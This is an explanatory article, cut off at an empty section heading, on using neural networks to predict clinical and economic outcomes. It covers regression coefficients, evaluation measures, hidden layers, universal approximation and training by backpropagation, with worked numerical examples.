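# Neural networks as predictors of economic and clinical outcomes: what hidden layers compute and what learned weights mean

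## The prediction task, and what a coefficient means in a regression

A feedforward neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns a list of measurements into a prediction. The calculation runs in one direction, from the measurements, through one or more rows of intermediate variables, to an output. The output may be a patient's risk of dying within a month, next quarter's inflation, or next month's return on a stock. A computer adjusts the weights until the formula reproduces the outcomes in a set of past records as closely as it can. Linear and logistic regression are much older and do the same job with far fewer numbers, each of which has an agreed interpretation. People who ask what a network's weights mean usually have that kind of interpretation in mind, so it comes first here.

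### Past cases and a new one

*Comparison of artificial neural network and logistic regression models* (Eftekhar, Mohammad and colleagues, 2005) uses the records of 1,271 patients with mainly head injuries at six university hospitals in Tehran. The records form a table with one row per patient. Seven columns hold the inputs, which a doctor can establish early on: age, blood pressure, pulse, breathing rate, a score for consciousness, a score for the severity of the injuries, and whether the patient had a breathing tube. The eighth column holds the outcome, death or survival, and 7.5% of the patients died. The task is to estimate a new patient's probability of death from the seven inputs.

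In the economic version of the task, each row is a month. Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, used American data, with some series starting in the early 1870s. Their inputs included interest rates, inflation, and the ratios of dividends and earnings to share prices. The outcome was the return on the S&P 500 share index over the following month or year, minus the interest an investor could have earned without risk. This outcome can be any number, and the rows are ordered in time, which matters for testing.

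### Linear regression

Sidebotham and Jones (2026), in *Core concepts in statistics and research methods. Part 7*, explain regression to anaesthetists with an invented set of 200 adults. They first predict weight from height alone. The method, ordinary least squares, picks the straight line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the data points, and the line is:

weight in kg = −7.8 + 0.5 × height in cm

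The coefficient of height is 0.5, so the prediction rises by half a kilogram for each extra centimetre. The intercept, −7.8, is the predicted weight at a height of zero, and it only sets the line's position.

When they predict weight from sex alone, men come out 12.7 kg heavier than women. When they put both inputs in, they get:

weight = 0.04 + 0.43 × height + 9.8 (if male)

Neither 12.7 nor 9.8 is a mistake. The first compares men with women, and the second compares men with women of the same height. Men in the data are taller on average, so part of the 12.7 kg was really height. The coefficient of height has moved too, from 0.5 to 0.43. The exact reading of a coefficient is therefore the change in the prediction when one input rises by one unit and the other inputs in the model stay fixed. People tend to forget the words "in the model". Add a third input, say waist size, and both numbers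 would very likely move again. (They can also move when nobody changes the list of inputs, a problem for a later section.)

The size of a raw coefficient doesn't show how much an input matters, because it depends on the unit in which the input is measured. *Binary Response Analysis Using Logistic Regression in Dentistry* gives age a coefficient of 0.371 in a model of high blood sugar, where one unit of age is ten years. If age were measured in single years, the coefficient would be 0.0371 and the predictions would be identical.

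This interpretation also assumes that an extra centimetre of height changes the prediction by the same amount for everyone. Two inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Sidebotham and Jones saw hints of an interaction between height and sex, since the separate lines for men and women were not quite parallel. They tried adding the product of height and sex as a further term, but left it out because it barely improved the fit. With that term, height would have had one slope for men and another for women, so there would have been no single "effect of height". In a regression the analyst has to add such terms, but the hidden units of a network can produce interactions that nobody specified.

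### Logistic regression and the log-odds scale

A straight line is a poor model of risk because it eventually predicts values below 0 or above 1. Logistic regression avoids this by fitting the line to the log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A risk of 50% has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. A risk of 90% has odds of 9 and log-odds of about 2.2, and the 7.5% death rate in Tehran has log-odds of about −2.5. Log-odds can take any value, so any sum of effects converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.

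Sidebotham and Jones again supply an example, with 400 simulated patients on a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs after cardiac surgery:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −1.1 + 0.05 × age

For a patient of 60, the right-hand side is 1.9, which corresponds to a risk of about 87%. (The article prints 65%, which does not follow from its formula.) Each further year of age adds 0.05 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e^0.05, or about 1.05. Medical papers report this multiplier as the odds ratio. The change in risk depends on the patient's age. Going from 20 to 21 adds about 1.2 percentage points, while going from 60 to 61 adds about 0.6.

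In these data, chronic kidney disease alone had an odds ratio of 2.03 for death. The odds ratio fell to 1.42 when the model also included age, sex and the reason for using the machine. Sidebotham and Jones had made kidney disease more common among older patients, so the 2.03 partly reflected the effect of age. They conclude that kidney disease is not an independent predictor of death. That conclusion is a little strong, because the 95% confidence interval for the adjusted odds ratio runs from 0.88 to 2.30, which is compatible with both no effect and a doubling of the odds.

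### What the reading leaves out

Keeping the other inputs fixed means changing one number in the formula, leaving the rest alone, and seeing how the output changes. This doesn't show whether anyone could make the same change to a patient, or what would happen if they did. Doctors put breathing tubes into the sickest patients, so a regression on hospital records could easily give the tube a large positive coefficient for death. That coefficient would be useful for prediction, but it would not be a reason to stop using tubes.

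*Reflection on modern methods* describes the conditions under which a coefficient estimates a causal effect. The analyst picks one input whose effect is in question, writes down assumptions about what causes what, and uses them to choose the other inputs. The estimate is only as good as those assumptions, and in general only the chosen input's coefficient can be read as a causal effect.

For example, suppose that age damages the kidneys and that kidney damage can cause death. A fair estimate of the effect of kidney disease then has to hold age fixed, because age raises the risk of both kidney disease and death. But the coefficient of age in the same model omits whatever harm age does through the kidneys, so the adjustment is right for kidney disease and wrong for age. In 2013, Westreich and Greenland named the habit of reading all the coefficients alike the "Table 2 fallacy", after the table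 where medical papers tend to print them. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* traces the error to using a single adjustment for every variable.

### Measuring how good the predictions are

A model can fit its own data perfectly and still fail to predict new cases. A lookup table of ten patients and their outcomes, for example, is right about all ten but can't predict the outcome of an eleventh. Analysts therefore fit a model on one part of the records, the training data, and measure its out-of-sample errors on records not used in the fitting. Eftekhar and colleagues drew 839 patients at random for training and kept 432 for testing, then repeated the draw 1,000 times.

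When the observations are months rather than patients, a random split would let a regression use later months to forecast earlier ones. Campbell and Thompson instead fitted each regression on the data up to one month, forecast the next, then moved forward and fitted it again. Many predictors that seem to work in the full data fail this test, and the ones that pass differ from study to study. In Campbell and Thompson's unrestricted monthly regressions, the only share-price ratios that beat a simple average were those based on earnings. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) reports that, of the predictors tested, only the dividend-price ratio had robust out-of-sample power.

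The share of correct predictions is a bad measure for a yes-or-no outcome. Predicting survival for every patient in the Tehran data would be right 92.5% of the time. Two other measures are standard.

The first is the AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived. Suppose two patients died, with predicted risks of 30% and 10%, and three survived, with predicted risks of 20%, 5% and 2%. Of the six possible pairs of one death and one survivor, the model ranks five correctly and one incorrectly (the 10% against the 20%), so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and random guessing gives 0.5 on average.

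Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Among 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about ten should die. If 20 die, the model is badly calibrated at that level, however well it ranks patients. A model can have either property without the other. Halving every predicted risk in the example above changes the calibration but leaves the AUC at 0.83. Predicting 7.5% for every patient in Tehran gets the average risk exactly right, but the AUC is 0.5 because the model doesn't rank the patients at all.

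For a numerical outcome such as a return, the usual measure is the out-of-sample R-squared, which sets the model against the dullest forecast available, the average of past returns:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of the squared errors of the historical average)

Suppose that returns over three months are 2%, −1% and 3%, and that the historical average is 1% throughout. The average misses by 1, 2 and 2 points, and the squares of these errors add up to 9. A model that forecasts 1.5%, 0.5% and 1.5% misses by 0.5, 1.5 and 1.5 points. Its squared errors add up to 4.75, so its R² is 1 − 4.75/9, or 47%. A model that forecasts 0%, 2% and 1% has squared errors that add up to 17, and an R² of −89%. Negative values are common in practice. When *Foreign Signal Radar* (2025) forecast the daily returns of S&P 500 stocks from foreign signals, ordinary least squares had a negative R²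 for every stock.

Studies also differ in the average they use. Campbell and Thompson average over the entire history since 1871, while *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026) averages over a rolling window of recent returns. An average over a short window is noisier and therefore easier to beat, so R² figures from different papers may not be comparable.

### Why an R-squared below 1% can be worth having

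Real figures for stock returns are about a hundred times smaller than the 47% above. In Campbell and Thompson's monthly data, one of the better predictors, the ten-year average of earnings per share divided by the share price, reached 0.43%.

They judge this number by what an investor could do with it. Without a forecast, an investor who likes high returns and dislikes variance keeps a constant share of wealth in stocks, and the average gain is proportional to S², the square of the Sharpe ratio (the average return above the safe rate, divided by its standard deviation). With a forecast, the investor holds more stocks in promising months and fewer in the others, and the average gain becomes proportional to (S² + R²) / (1 − R²). When S² and R² are small, the proportional improvement is close to R²/S². The monthly Sharpe ratio of American stocks since 1871 was 0.108, so S² is about 1.2%. An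 R² of 0.43% then raises the average return on the portfolio by 0.43/1.2, or about 36%.

Part of that 36% is payment for extra risk, and the calculation ignores trading costs. When Campbell and Thompson allowed for risk and barred extreme positions, gains worth half a percentage point a year were still common. By the same reasoning, a monthly R² of 10% would be, in their words, "too profitable to believe", and should be checked for an error.

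If a well-calibrated model of the Tehran patients had an R² of 0.43%, its predicted risks would have a standard deviation of only 1.7 percentage points. This is because R² for such a model is the variance of the predicted risks divided by the variance of the outcome, and the outcome variance at a death rate of 7.5% is 0.075 × 0.925, or about 0.069. Nearly everyone would get a predicted risk between 4% and 11%, and the AUC would be around 0.57. A doctor could not use such predictions to make decisions about a particular patient. An investor can profit from predictions this weak by making the same slightly favourable bet every month for decades, but a doctor has to make a single decision about a single patient. Competition among investors also removes easy profits, whereas the signs of a head injury stay informative however many doctors use them, so a high score in medicine is not suspicious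 in itself.

### How networks entered the two fields

Neural networks reached medicine and economics at about the same time, soon after Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams popularised the standard training method, backpropagation, in 1986. White (1988), in *Economic prediction using neural networks*, searched the daily returns of IBM shares for nonlinear patterns. In the same year, according to *Deep Learning Macroeconomics*, Dutta and Shekhar used networks to predict corporate bond ratings. By 1990 Odom and Sharda had applied one to bankruptcy, and Fujitsu and Nikko Securities were building a system to time trades on the Tokyo stock market. Baxt (1990), in *Use of an Artificial Neural Network for Data Analysis in Clinical Decision-Making*, trained a network on half of a group of 356 emergency patients with chest pain and tested it on the rest. It detected 92% of the heart attacks and correctly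 ruled out a heart attack in 96% of the patients who had not had one, though the test half included only about 60 heart attacks. In a second study, of 331 patients, Baxt compared a network with the doctors who had treated them. The network detected 97.2% of the heart attacks and the doctors 77.7%, but Baxt called for a larger trial on new patients before anyone relied on the result.

Those networks had no table of coefficients. Fifteen years later, Eftekhar and colleagues still listed this among the most criticised features of the method. A network has many weights, but none of them is the change in the prediction per unit of age.

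## What a hidden layer does to the inputs

A logistic regression computes the log-odds directly from the inputs. A neural network first computes new variables from the inputs, then runs the regression on them. The new variables are called hidden units because no column of the data contains them.

### The formula for one hidden layer

Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant, and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function g. For unit number k and inputs x1 to xp:

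h_k = g(b_k + w_k1·x1 + w_k2·x2 + … + w_kp·xp)

The numbers w are the weights and b_k is the bias term, which has nothing to do with bias in the statistical sense and works like the intercept of a regression. The function g is the activation function. A row of K units that all take the same inputs forms a hidden layer, and the output layer adds the units up with weights of its own:

output = b_0 + v_1·h_1 + v_2·h_2 + … + v_K·h_K

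If the outcome is a number, such as next quarter's inflation, the output is the forecast. If the outcome is death or survival, the output is the log-odds of death, which 1/(1 + e^(−output)) converts to a risk. The last step is therefore an ordinary linear or logistic regression, as James et al. (2023) point out in *Deep Learning*, a chapter of a widely used statistics textbook. The hidden layer computes the predictors for this regression from the inputs, so they are not variables that anyone measured.

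Early networks mostly used one of two activation functions, the sigmoid, which is the S-shaped curve that turns log-odds into a probability, or tanh, a similar curve that runs from −1 to 1. Most current networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU) because it takes less computation. ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The bias term sets the point at which a ReLU unit's output becomes positive. For example, ReLU(x − 1) stays at zero until x passes 1.

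Hidden layers add many parameters. A logistic regression on the seven Tehran inputs has eight coefficients. A network with five hidden units on the same inputs has 46 parameters, with eight for each hidden unit (seven weights and a bias) and six for the output layer. James et al. describe a network that recognises handwritten digits from 784 pixels, using hidden layers of 256 and 128 units. It has 235,146 parameters, while the corresponding regression has 7,065.

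Without a nonlinear activation function, these extra numbers would add nothing. Suppose a hidden unit is a weighted sum, h = a + b·x, and the output is c + d·h. Substituting gives (c + d·a) + (d·b)·x, which is still a straight line in x. The same holds with many inputs, units and layers, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. Such a network, whatever its size, is a linear regression, or a logistic regression if the output is a log-odds.

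### A network with two risk markers

The following network is small enough to check by hand, and later sections return to it. A patient has two yes-or-no risk markers, x1 and x2, each coded 1 if present and 0 if absent. The network has two hidden units and predicts the log-odds of death:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

log-odds = −3 + h1 + 2·h2

| Markers present | h1 | h2 | Log-odds | Risk |
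|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | −3 | 4.7% |
| One (either) | 1 | 0 | −2 | 11.9% |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 1 | 73.1% |

The first unit counts the markers. The second unit detects whether both are present, because its weighted sum is zero with one marker and positive only with both. One marker raises the log-odds by 1, and adding the other raises them by 3 more.

A logistic regression on x1 and x2 can't do this. Its log-odds are a + b1·x1 + b2·x2, so the second marker adds b2 whether or not the first is present. Matching the first two rows of the table requires a = −3 and b1 = b2 = 1, which gives patients with both markers log-odds of −1 and a risk of 26.9%. A regression fitted to real patients would spread the error across the groups. With equal numbers of patients in each of the four combinations and these true risks, the best-fitting logistic regression predicts risks of 1.4%, 15.3% and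 69.8% for patients with neither, one and both markers. The prediction is fairly close for the sickest patients, but for the healthiest it is less than a third of the true risk.

A product term x1·x2 with a coefficient of 2 would let the regression match the table exactly. The network gets the same result from two sums and a cutoff. An analyst with 50 markers would have 1,225 possible pairwise product terms to consider, not counting products of three markers.

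### Regions with a linear rule in each

Now let the two markers be graded measurements rather than yes-or-no, so that x1 and x2 can take any value. Each ReLU unit is zero on one side of a straight boundary and linear on the other. Here the boundaries are the lines x1 + x2 = 0 and x1 + x2 = 1, and they cut the plane of possible patients into three strips:

| Region | Units switched on | Log-odds |
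|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 at most 0 | none | −3 |
| x1 + x2 between 0 and 1 | h1 | −3 + x1 + x2 |
| x1 + x2 above 1 | h1 and h2 | −5 + 3·x1 + 3·x2 |

Inside each strip the network is an ordinary logistic regression with ordinary coefficients. The coefficient of x1 is 0 in the first, 1 in the second and 3 in the third. So the reading of a coefficient from the previous section survives, but only locally: there is a change in log-odds per unit of x1 for this patient, and a different one for a patient in another strip. (The rule in the third strip is also what the whole network would collapse to without the activation function.)

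The same holds for any ReLU network. The pattern of units that are on and off determines the region, and *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025) writes this pattern as a string of zeros and ones. With three inputs the boundaries are planes, and with more they are hyperplanes. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) gives the largest number of regions that one hidden layer of n units can make from p inputs, which is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, p). Two units and two inputs allow 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 regions, but the marker network has only three because its boundaries are parallel. Ten units on the seven Tehran inputs allow 968 regions, more than the 839 patients in the training set. Most of these regions would contain no patients, so the network's rule there would come from data in other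 regions.

### What depth adds

In a network with two hidden layers, the units of the second layer take the outputs of the first as their inputs. Montúfar and colleagues explain the effect by comparing it to folding paper. Take one input x between 0 and 1 and two ReLU units combined as follows:

t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5)

The function t(x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. The values 0.2 and 0.8 both give 0.4, so the next layer computes the same output for both. Feeding t(x) into a second copy of the same two units gives two peaks and four straight pieces, and a third copy gives eight pieces. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) works through the version with four units per layer, in which L layers give 4^L pieces. Five such layers contain 20 units and produce 1,024 pieces, while a single layer of 20 units can produce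 at most 21.

That comparison is correct, but it applies to weights chosen by a mathematician. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, added a little random noise to the weights of a folding network of this type, and most of its linear regions disappeared. They also proved that in a network with random weights, the average number of regions along a line grows only in proportion to the number of units, whatever the depth. When they trained networks on handwritten digits, the number of regions along a line stayed close to the number of units throughout training, although the networks classified 95% to 98% of new digits correctly. Montúfar and colleagues had correctly argued that their constructions survive small enough changes in the weights, but ordinary training seems not to end up anywhere near such weights.

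When a network has more inputs than hidden units, the maximum number of regions is larger for a shallow network than for a deep one, according to *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017). This would apply to an economist using a hundred monthly series and a few dozen units. The number of regions measures how complicated a function a network could compute, not how well it forecasts. The evidence on whether extra layers improve predictions about patients and prices comes later.

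### The universal approximation theorem

With enough hidden units, a single layer can come as close as anyone likes to any continuous function. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved the best-known version. Let σ be any continuous function that tends to 1 for large positive arguments and to 0 for large negative ones. Let f be any continuous function of n inputs that each lie between 0 and 1. Then for every margin of error ε > 0 there is a finite sum

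G(x) = α_1·σ(w_1·x + θ_1) + … + α_N·σ(w_N·x + θ_N)

such that |G(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in that range. Here w_j·x is a weighted sum of the inputs, so G is exactly a network with one hidden layer of N units. The range from 0 to 1 is hardly a restriction, since an analyst can rescale any bounded input to fit it.

Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989) independently proved a similar result by a different method in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*. Their version allows any non-decreasing σ that runs from 0 to 1, even one with jumps, and inputs from any closed and bounded set. Hornik (1991) showed in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks* that any continuous, bounded and non-constant σ works, even if it is not S-shaped.

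Some condition is necessary, because polynomials fail. James et al. use squaring as the activation function to show how two units can produce a pure interaction:

¼·(x1 + x2)² − ¼·(x1 − x2)² = x1·x2

However many squaring units are added together, the result is at most a quadratic, which can't follow a risk that rises and then levels off. Hornik's condition excludes ReLU because ReLU isn't bounded. But two ReLU units can be combined as ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1), which rises from 0 to 1 and stays there, and the 1989 theorem allows functions of this kind. *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (Berzal, 2026) gives the general result, published by Leshno and colleagues in 1993, that a continuous activation function gives universal approximation if and only if it is not a polynomial.

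### What the theorem does not promise

The universal approximation theorem is too weak to justify expecting good predictions from networks, though people often cite it for that purpose. For one thing, it sets no limit on the number of units a network may need.

The number of hidden units needed is easy to work out for one input. A ReLU network can join points on a curve with straight lines, using one unit for each change of slope. Approximating x² between 0 and 1 to within 0.01 takes five straight pieces and five units, and approximating it to within 0.0001 takes 50 of each. With seven inputs, cutting each range into five gives 5^7 = 78,125 cells. Cybenko suspected "quite strongly" that most approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms".

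*Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (Barron, 1993) showed that for functions that do not oscillate too much, n well-chosen units bring the average squared error down to a constant divided by n, whatever the number of inputs. The exact condition is that the function's Fourier transform, multiplied by the frequency, has a finite integral. But the constant depends on the function and can be very large, and nobody can check whether the true relation between a head injury and death meets the condition.

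The theorem also does not provide a way to find the weights. Cybenko's proof assumes that these networks cannot approximate some continuous function and derives a contradiction, so it does not produce any weights. They have to be found by training, which may fail.

The gap between approximating a function and predicting an outcome is even wider. The theorem assumes that f is known at every point, but a hospital has a finite number of patients and knows only whether each one died, not their risk. Hornik and colleagues prove in the same paper that a network with n hidden units can pass exactly through any n data points with different inputs. A network with 839 units could therefore reproduce the outcome of every training patient in Tehran, provided no two had identical records, but it would be no more useful for the next patient than the lookup table in the previous section.

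Hornik and colleagues wrote that any failure in applications must come from poor learning, too few hidden units or "the lack of a deterministic relationship between input and target". Medicine and finance usually lack such a relationship. Two patients with the same seven measurements can have different outcomes, and even the best possible function of those measurements can only give the patients' shared risk. If less than 1% of the variance in monthly stock returns is predictable, adding hidden units won't increase that share.

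Even a perfect fit to the data does not determine the function between the data points. The marker network and the regression with a product term agree on all four combinations of yes-or-no markers. If the laboratory starts to report borderline results as 0.5, however, the two models disagree about a patient who is borderline on both markers. The network gives log-odds of −2 and a risk of 11.9%, and the regression gives −1.5 and 18.2%. The original data include no borderline results, so they cannot show which prediction is right. Beyond the range of the data, the predictions depend on the choice of activation function. If nobody in the records was older than 90, a ReLU network extends its last linear rule to a patient of 97, whereas a tanh network's predictions tend to flatten out.

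And the theorem attaches no meaning to the units. Here is another network for the two markers:

log-odds = −2 + 3·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

The second network gives every patient the same risk as the first, even with graded measurements, as long as neither marker's value is below zero. But it replaces the unit that counted markers with one that switches on when markers are missing and lowers the risk. Explaining the first network as counting markers therefore describes one way of writing the function, and the other way predicts equally well.

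### Learned and random hidden weights

In the networks described so far, training adjusts the hidden weights and the output weights together, so the derived variables are themselves fitted to the outcome. This is what people normally mean by a neural network.

An older and simpler alternative is to draw the hidden weights at random and fit only the output weights. Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958 had a hidden layer of this kind. The hidden units are then fixed functions of the inputs, known as random features, and fitting the output weights is an ordinary regression on them. With squared error, a formula gives the best output weights directly, so there is no search that could get stuck.

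For the two markers, suppose that the random draw gives these units:

r1 = ReLU(0.8·x1 − 0.3·x2 + 0.1)

r2 = ReLU(−0.5·x1 + 0.9·x2 − 0.2)

Output weights of 1.25 and 1.61, with a constant of −3.125, reproduce the log-odds for no marker and for either marker alone, but they give a risk of 11.4% instead of 73.1% when both markers are present. Neither unit responds specifically to the combination, and no choice of output weights can fit all four cases.

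Suppose the third random unit is r3 = ReLU(0.6·x1 + 0.4·x2 − 0.7). It happens to equal 0.3 when both markers are present and zero otherwise. With an output weight of about 10.2 on r3, the network matches the table exactly. Random features usually work this way. With enough draws, some of them or some combination of them will fit the data, but the output weights can be large and have no obvious interpretation.

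Fixing the hidden units in advance can require many more of them. Barron compared units that adapt to the function with sums of n terms fixed beforehand. Over the same class of functions, with d inputs, no fixed set of terms can guarantee a squared error that shrinks faster than (1/n)^(2/d). With seven inputs, halving the error could take about 11 times as many fixed terms but only twice as many adjustable units. This is a worst case, and random features can approximate some functions easily. Economists have forecast stock returns with thousands of random features, as a later section discusses.

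Learned hidden weights depend on the data, so it makes sense to ask what they reflect, even if the answer is hard to get. In a network with random hidden weights, those weights are set without using the data, so whatever the model has learned is in its output weights.

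## How training sets the weights from historical data

The weights of the marker network were chosen by hand to give a particular table of risks, but with real patients nobody knows the right table. Training instead starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps to bring the predictions closer to the recorded outcomes. Each step requires a measure of how wrong the predictions are and a way to work out how every weight affects that measure.

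### The loss

Training minimises a measure of prediction error called the loss. For a numerical outcome, such as next quarter's inflation, the loss is usually the average of (prediction − outcome)² over the training records. Ordinary least squares minimises the same quantity, so a linear regression and a network can use the same loss and differ only in the formula they fit.

For a yes-or-no outcome the usual loss is the cross-entropy. Let y be 1 if the patient died and 0 if not, and let p be the predicted risk. The loss for that patient is:

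−[y·ln(p) + (1 − y)·ln(1 − p)]

A patient who died with a predicted risk of 73.1% adds −ln(0.731), or 0.313, to the cross-entropy loss. A survivor with the same predicted risk adds −ln(0.269), or 1.313, and a patient who died with a predicted risk of 1% adds 4.6.

The model assigns probability p to death and 1 − p to survival. If patients are independent, the probability of the whole set of recorded outcomes, known as the likelihood, is the product of the probabilities assigned to each patient's recorded outcome. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the minus sign in the cross-entropy formula turns the maximum into a minimum. The weights with the lowest cross-entropy therefore make the recorded outcomes most probable. Logistic regression uses the same criterion.

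Suppose that 100 patients have identical measurements and 30 of them died. The network predicts the same risk of death, p, for all of them, and their total cross-entropy loss, −30·ln(p) − 70·ln(1 − p), is lowest at p = 0.30. Minimizing this loss therefore pulls predicted risks towards observed frequencies, at least in the training data.

Minimizing squared error also maximizes the likelihood of the data if outcomes are normally distributed around the prediction with a fixed spread. Economic data often contain more extreme months than a normal distribution would produce, and squaring the errors lets a few of those months dominate the fit. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, fitted their central forecasts of unemployment by minimizing absolute error instead, which grows only in proportion to the size of the miss.

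### Gradient descent and the chain rule

The gradient of the loss with respect to a weight is the rate at which the loss changes when that weight changes and all the others stay fixed. Gradient descent computes the gradient for every weight and then updates them all at once:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The minus sign moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate is a small number that sets the length of the step. If the rate is too large, the step can overshoot and raise the loss.

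A network applies one function to the result of another, so the chain rule of calculus gives its gradients. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) introduces the method with two functions, z = 3x + 1 and L = z². At x = 1, z is 4, so L changes at a rate of 2z = 8 per unit of z. Since z changes at a rate of 3 per unit of x, L changes at a rate of 8 × 3 = 24 per unit of x.

Backpropagation does the same for a whole network. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes a forward pass that computes the units' values and the loss, then a backward pass that applies the chain rule from the loss back to the weights. All the weights that feed a hidden unit share the derivative of the loss with respect to that unit, so the computer calculates it only once, which keeps the method practical with many thousands of weights.

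### One step for one patient

For a patient who had both markers and died, the marker network's forward pass gives h1 = 2, h2 = 1, log-odds of 1 and a predicted risk of 73.1%.

The backward pass starts at the output. For a death, the loss changes at a rate of −1/p per unit of risk, and the risk changes at a rate of p(1 − p) per unit of log-odds. Their product is p − 1, or −0.269. In general, the product is p − y, the predicted risk minus the recorded outcome. This difference is the error. *A Probabilistic Representation of Deep Learning for Improving The Information Theoretic Interpretability* (2020) derives the same expression for any number of outcome categories.

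Both ReLU units are switched on, so each has a slope of 1 and drops out of the products. With a learning rate of 0.1, the step is:

| Number | Gradient | Value | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output constant b_0 | error | −0.269 | −3 | −2.973 |
| Output weight v_1 | error × h1 | −0.538 | 1 | 1.054 |
| Output weight v_2 | error × h2 | −0.269 | 2 | 2.027 |
| Each weight into h1 | error × v_1 × marker | −0.269 | 1 | 1.027 |
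| Bias term of h1 | error × v_1 | −0.269 | 0 | 0.027 |
| Each weight into h2 | error × v_2 × marker | −0.538 | 1 | 1.054 |
| Bias term of h2 | error × v_2 | −0.538 | −1 | −0.946 |

With the new numbers, h1 is 2.081, h2 is 1.161, the log-odds are 1.573 and the risk is 82.8%.

How far each weight moved depended on all the others, because every gradient contains the error, which depends on all nine numbers in the network. The patient's markers had the same values for both hidden units, so the weights into h2 moved twice as far as the weights into h1 only because v_2 was 2 and v_1 was 1. How far a marker's weight moves therefore doesn't measure how much we learned about that marker from the patient's death.

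For a patient who had only the first marker and died, the predicted risk is 11.9%, so the error is −0.881, more than three times as large. But h2 is switched off for this patient, so the training step would not change any of h2's three numbers, v_2, or the weights of the absent marker.

The step also changed the predictions for patients whose data it didn't use. The predicted risk rose from 11.9% to 16.2% for patients with one marker and from 4.7% to 5.0% for those with none. Before the step, the second unit's output was zero unless both markers were present. It is now 0.108 with one marker, so "detects both markers" describes the unit only roughly.

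### From one step to a trained network

Training repeats such steps thousands of times. Steps based on one patient at a time are erratic, and averaging the gradients over all the records makes each step slow, so training commonly uses mini-batches, which are small random groups of records. With batches of 32, the 839 Tehran training patients give 27 steps per pass through the data, or epoch. Roughly one batch in twelve would contain no deaths, and the step from such a batch pushes the predicted risks down. This noise largely averages out over many steps, but the fitted function still depends a little on the order of the records.

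Most current work replaces the plain update with Adam, which Kingma and Ba proposed in 2014. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of the squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Weights with small gradients therefore move about as far as weights with large ones. On the first step, every weight moves by almost exactly the learning rate. In the example above, Adam would move all nine numbers by 0.1 and raise the risk to 91%. This scaling can matter for a rare diagnosis, whose weight has a gradient of zero in most batches and would barely move under the plain update.

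The starting weights have to be random because two hidden units with the same starting weights would receive the same gradients at every step, remain identical, and act as a single unit. Software usually draws small values centred on zero, so the network's initial output barely changes with its inputs. The trained weights depend on the starting values, so networks trained from different random seeds can give different predictions where data are sparse.

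### Stopping the network from fitting noise

The loss on the training data can keep falling long after predictions for new cases have started to get worse. Analysts therefore set aside a second group of records, the validation data, to decide when to stop training, and a third, the test data, for the final measurement. The test data must not be used for any decision, because choosing the best of many networks on the same records favors networks that did well on those records by chance.

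Early stopping ends training when the validation loss has stopped improving. Since the network's function starts out nearly flat, a shorter training run leaves it smoother. Christensen, Siggaard and Veliyev (2022), in *A machine learning approach to volatility forecasting*, predicted how much the share prices of Dow Jones companies would fluctuate. They trained for up to 500 epochs and stopped if 100 passed without improvement.

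A weight penalty adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, where λ is a constant the analyst chooses. This adds 2λ times the weight to each weight's gradient, which pulls the weight towards zero at every training step. A weight stays far from zero only if that improves the fit to the data enough to offset the penalty. The fitted function becomes flatter as λ grows and is nearly constant when λ is very large.

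Chi and colleagues measured how much shrinkage matters when data are scarce. They forecast the next month's change in American unemployment from 130 monthly series, using networks with at most two hidden layers of two to eight units. In the test years, from 2000 onwards, median forecasts from networks trained without shrinkage had absolute errors about 50% larger than those of a constant forecast equal to the median of past changes. With the amount of shrinkage that had worked best in the validation years, the errors were about 5% smaller than the constant forecast's, a difference that could be due to chance. The gains were larger for forecasts of the upper tail of the distribution, which describe the risk of a sharp rise in unemployment.

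Dropout sets the output of randomly chosen hidden units to zero during each training step, so the fitted function can't depend on any single unit. The network uses all its units when predicting. In the marker network, only h2 carries the extra risk of having both markers. With dropout, h2 would be missing from many training steps, so training would spread that extra risk over several units. This makes predictions more stable but individual units harder to interpret.

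Averaging over seeds means training several networks from different random starts and averaging their predictions. This shrinks bends that appear in only one network and keeps those that the data produce in all of them. The squared error of the averaged prediction is never larger than the average of the networks' squared errors. For example, if two networks forecast returns of 1% and 3% and the outcome is 1.5%, their squared errors are 0.25 and 2.25, which average 1.25, while the averaged forecast of 2% has a squared error of 0.25.

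Christensen and colleagues trained 100 networks with different seeds and ranked them on validation data. In a check with 2,000 days of training data and the full set of predictors, the best single network with one hidden layer had 1.05 times the squared error of a linear benchmark. The average of the best ten had 0.93 times the benchmark's squared error. Averaging also helped the networks with two, three and four layers.

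### Economic data need a test in time order

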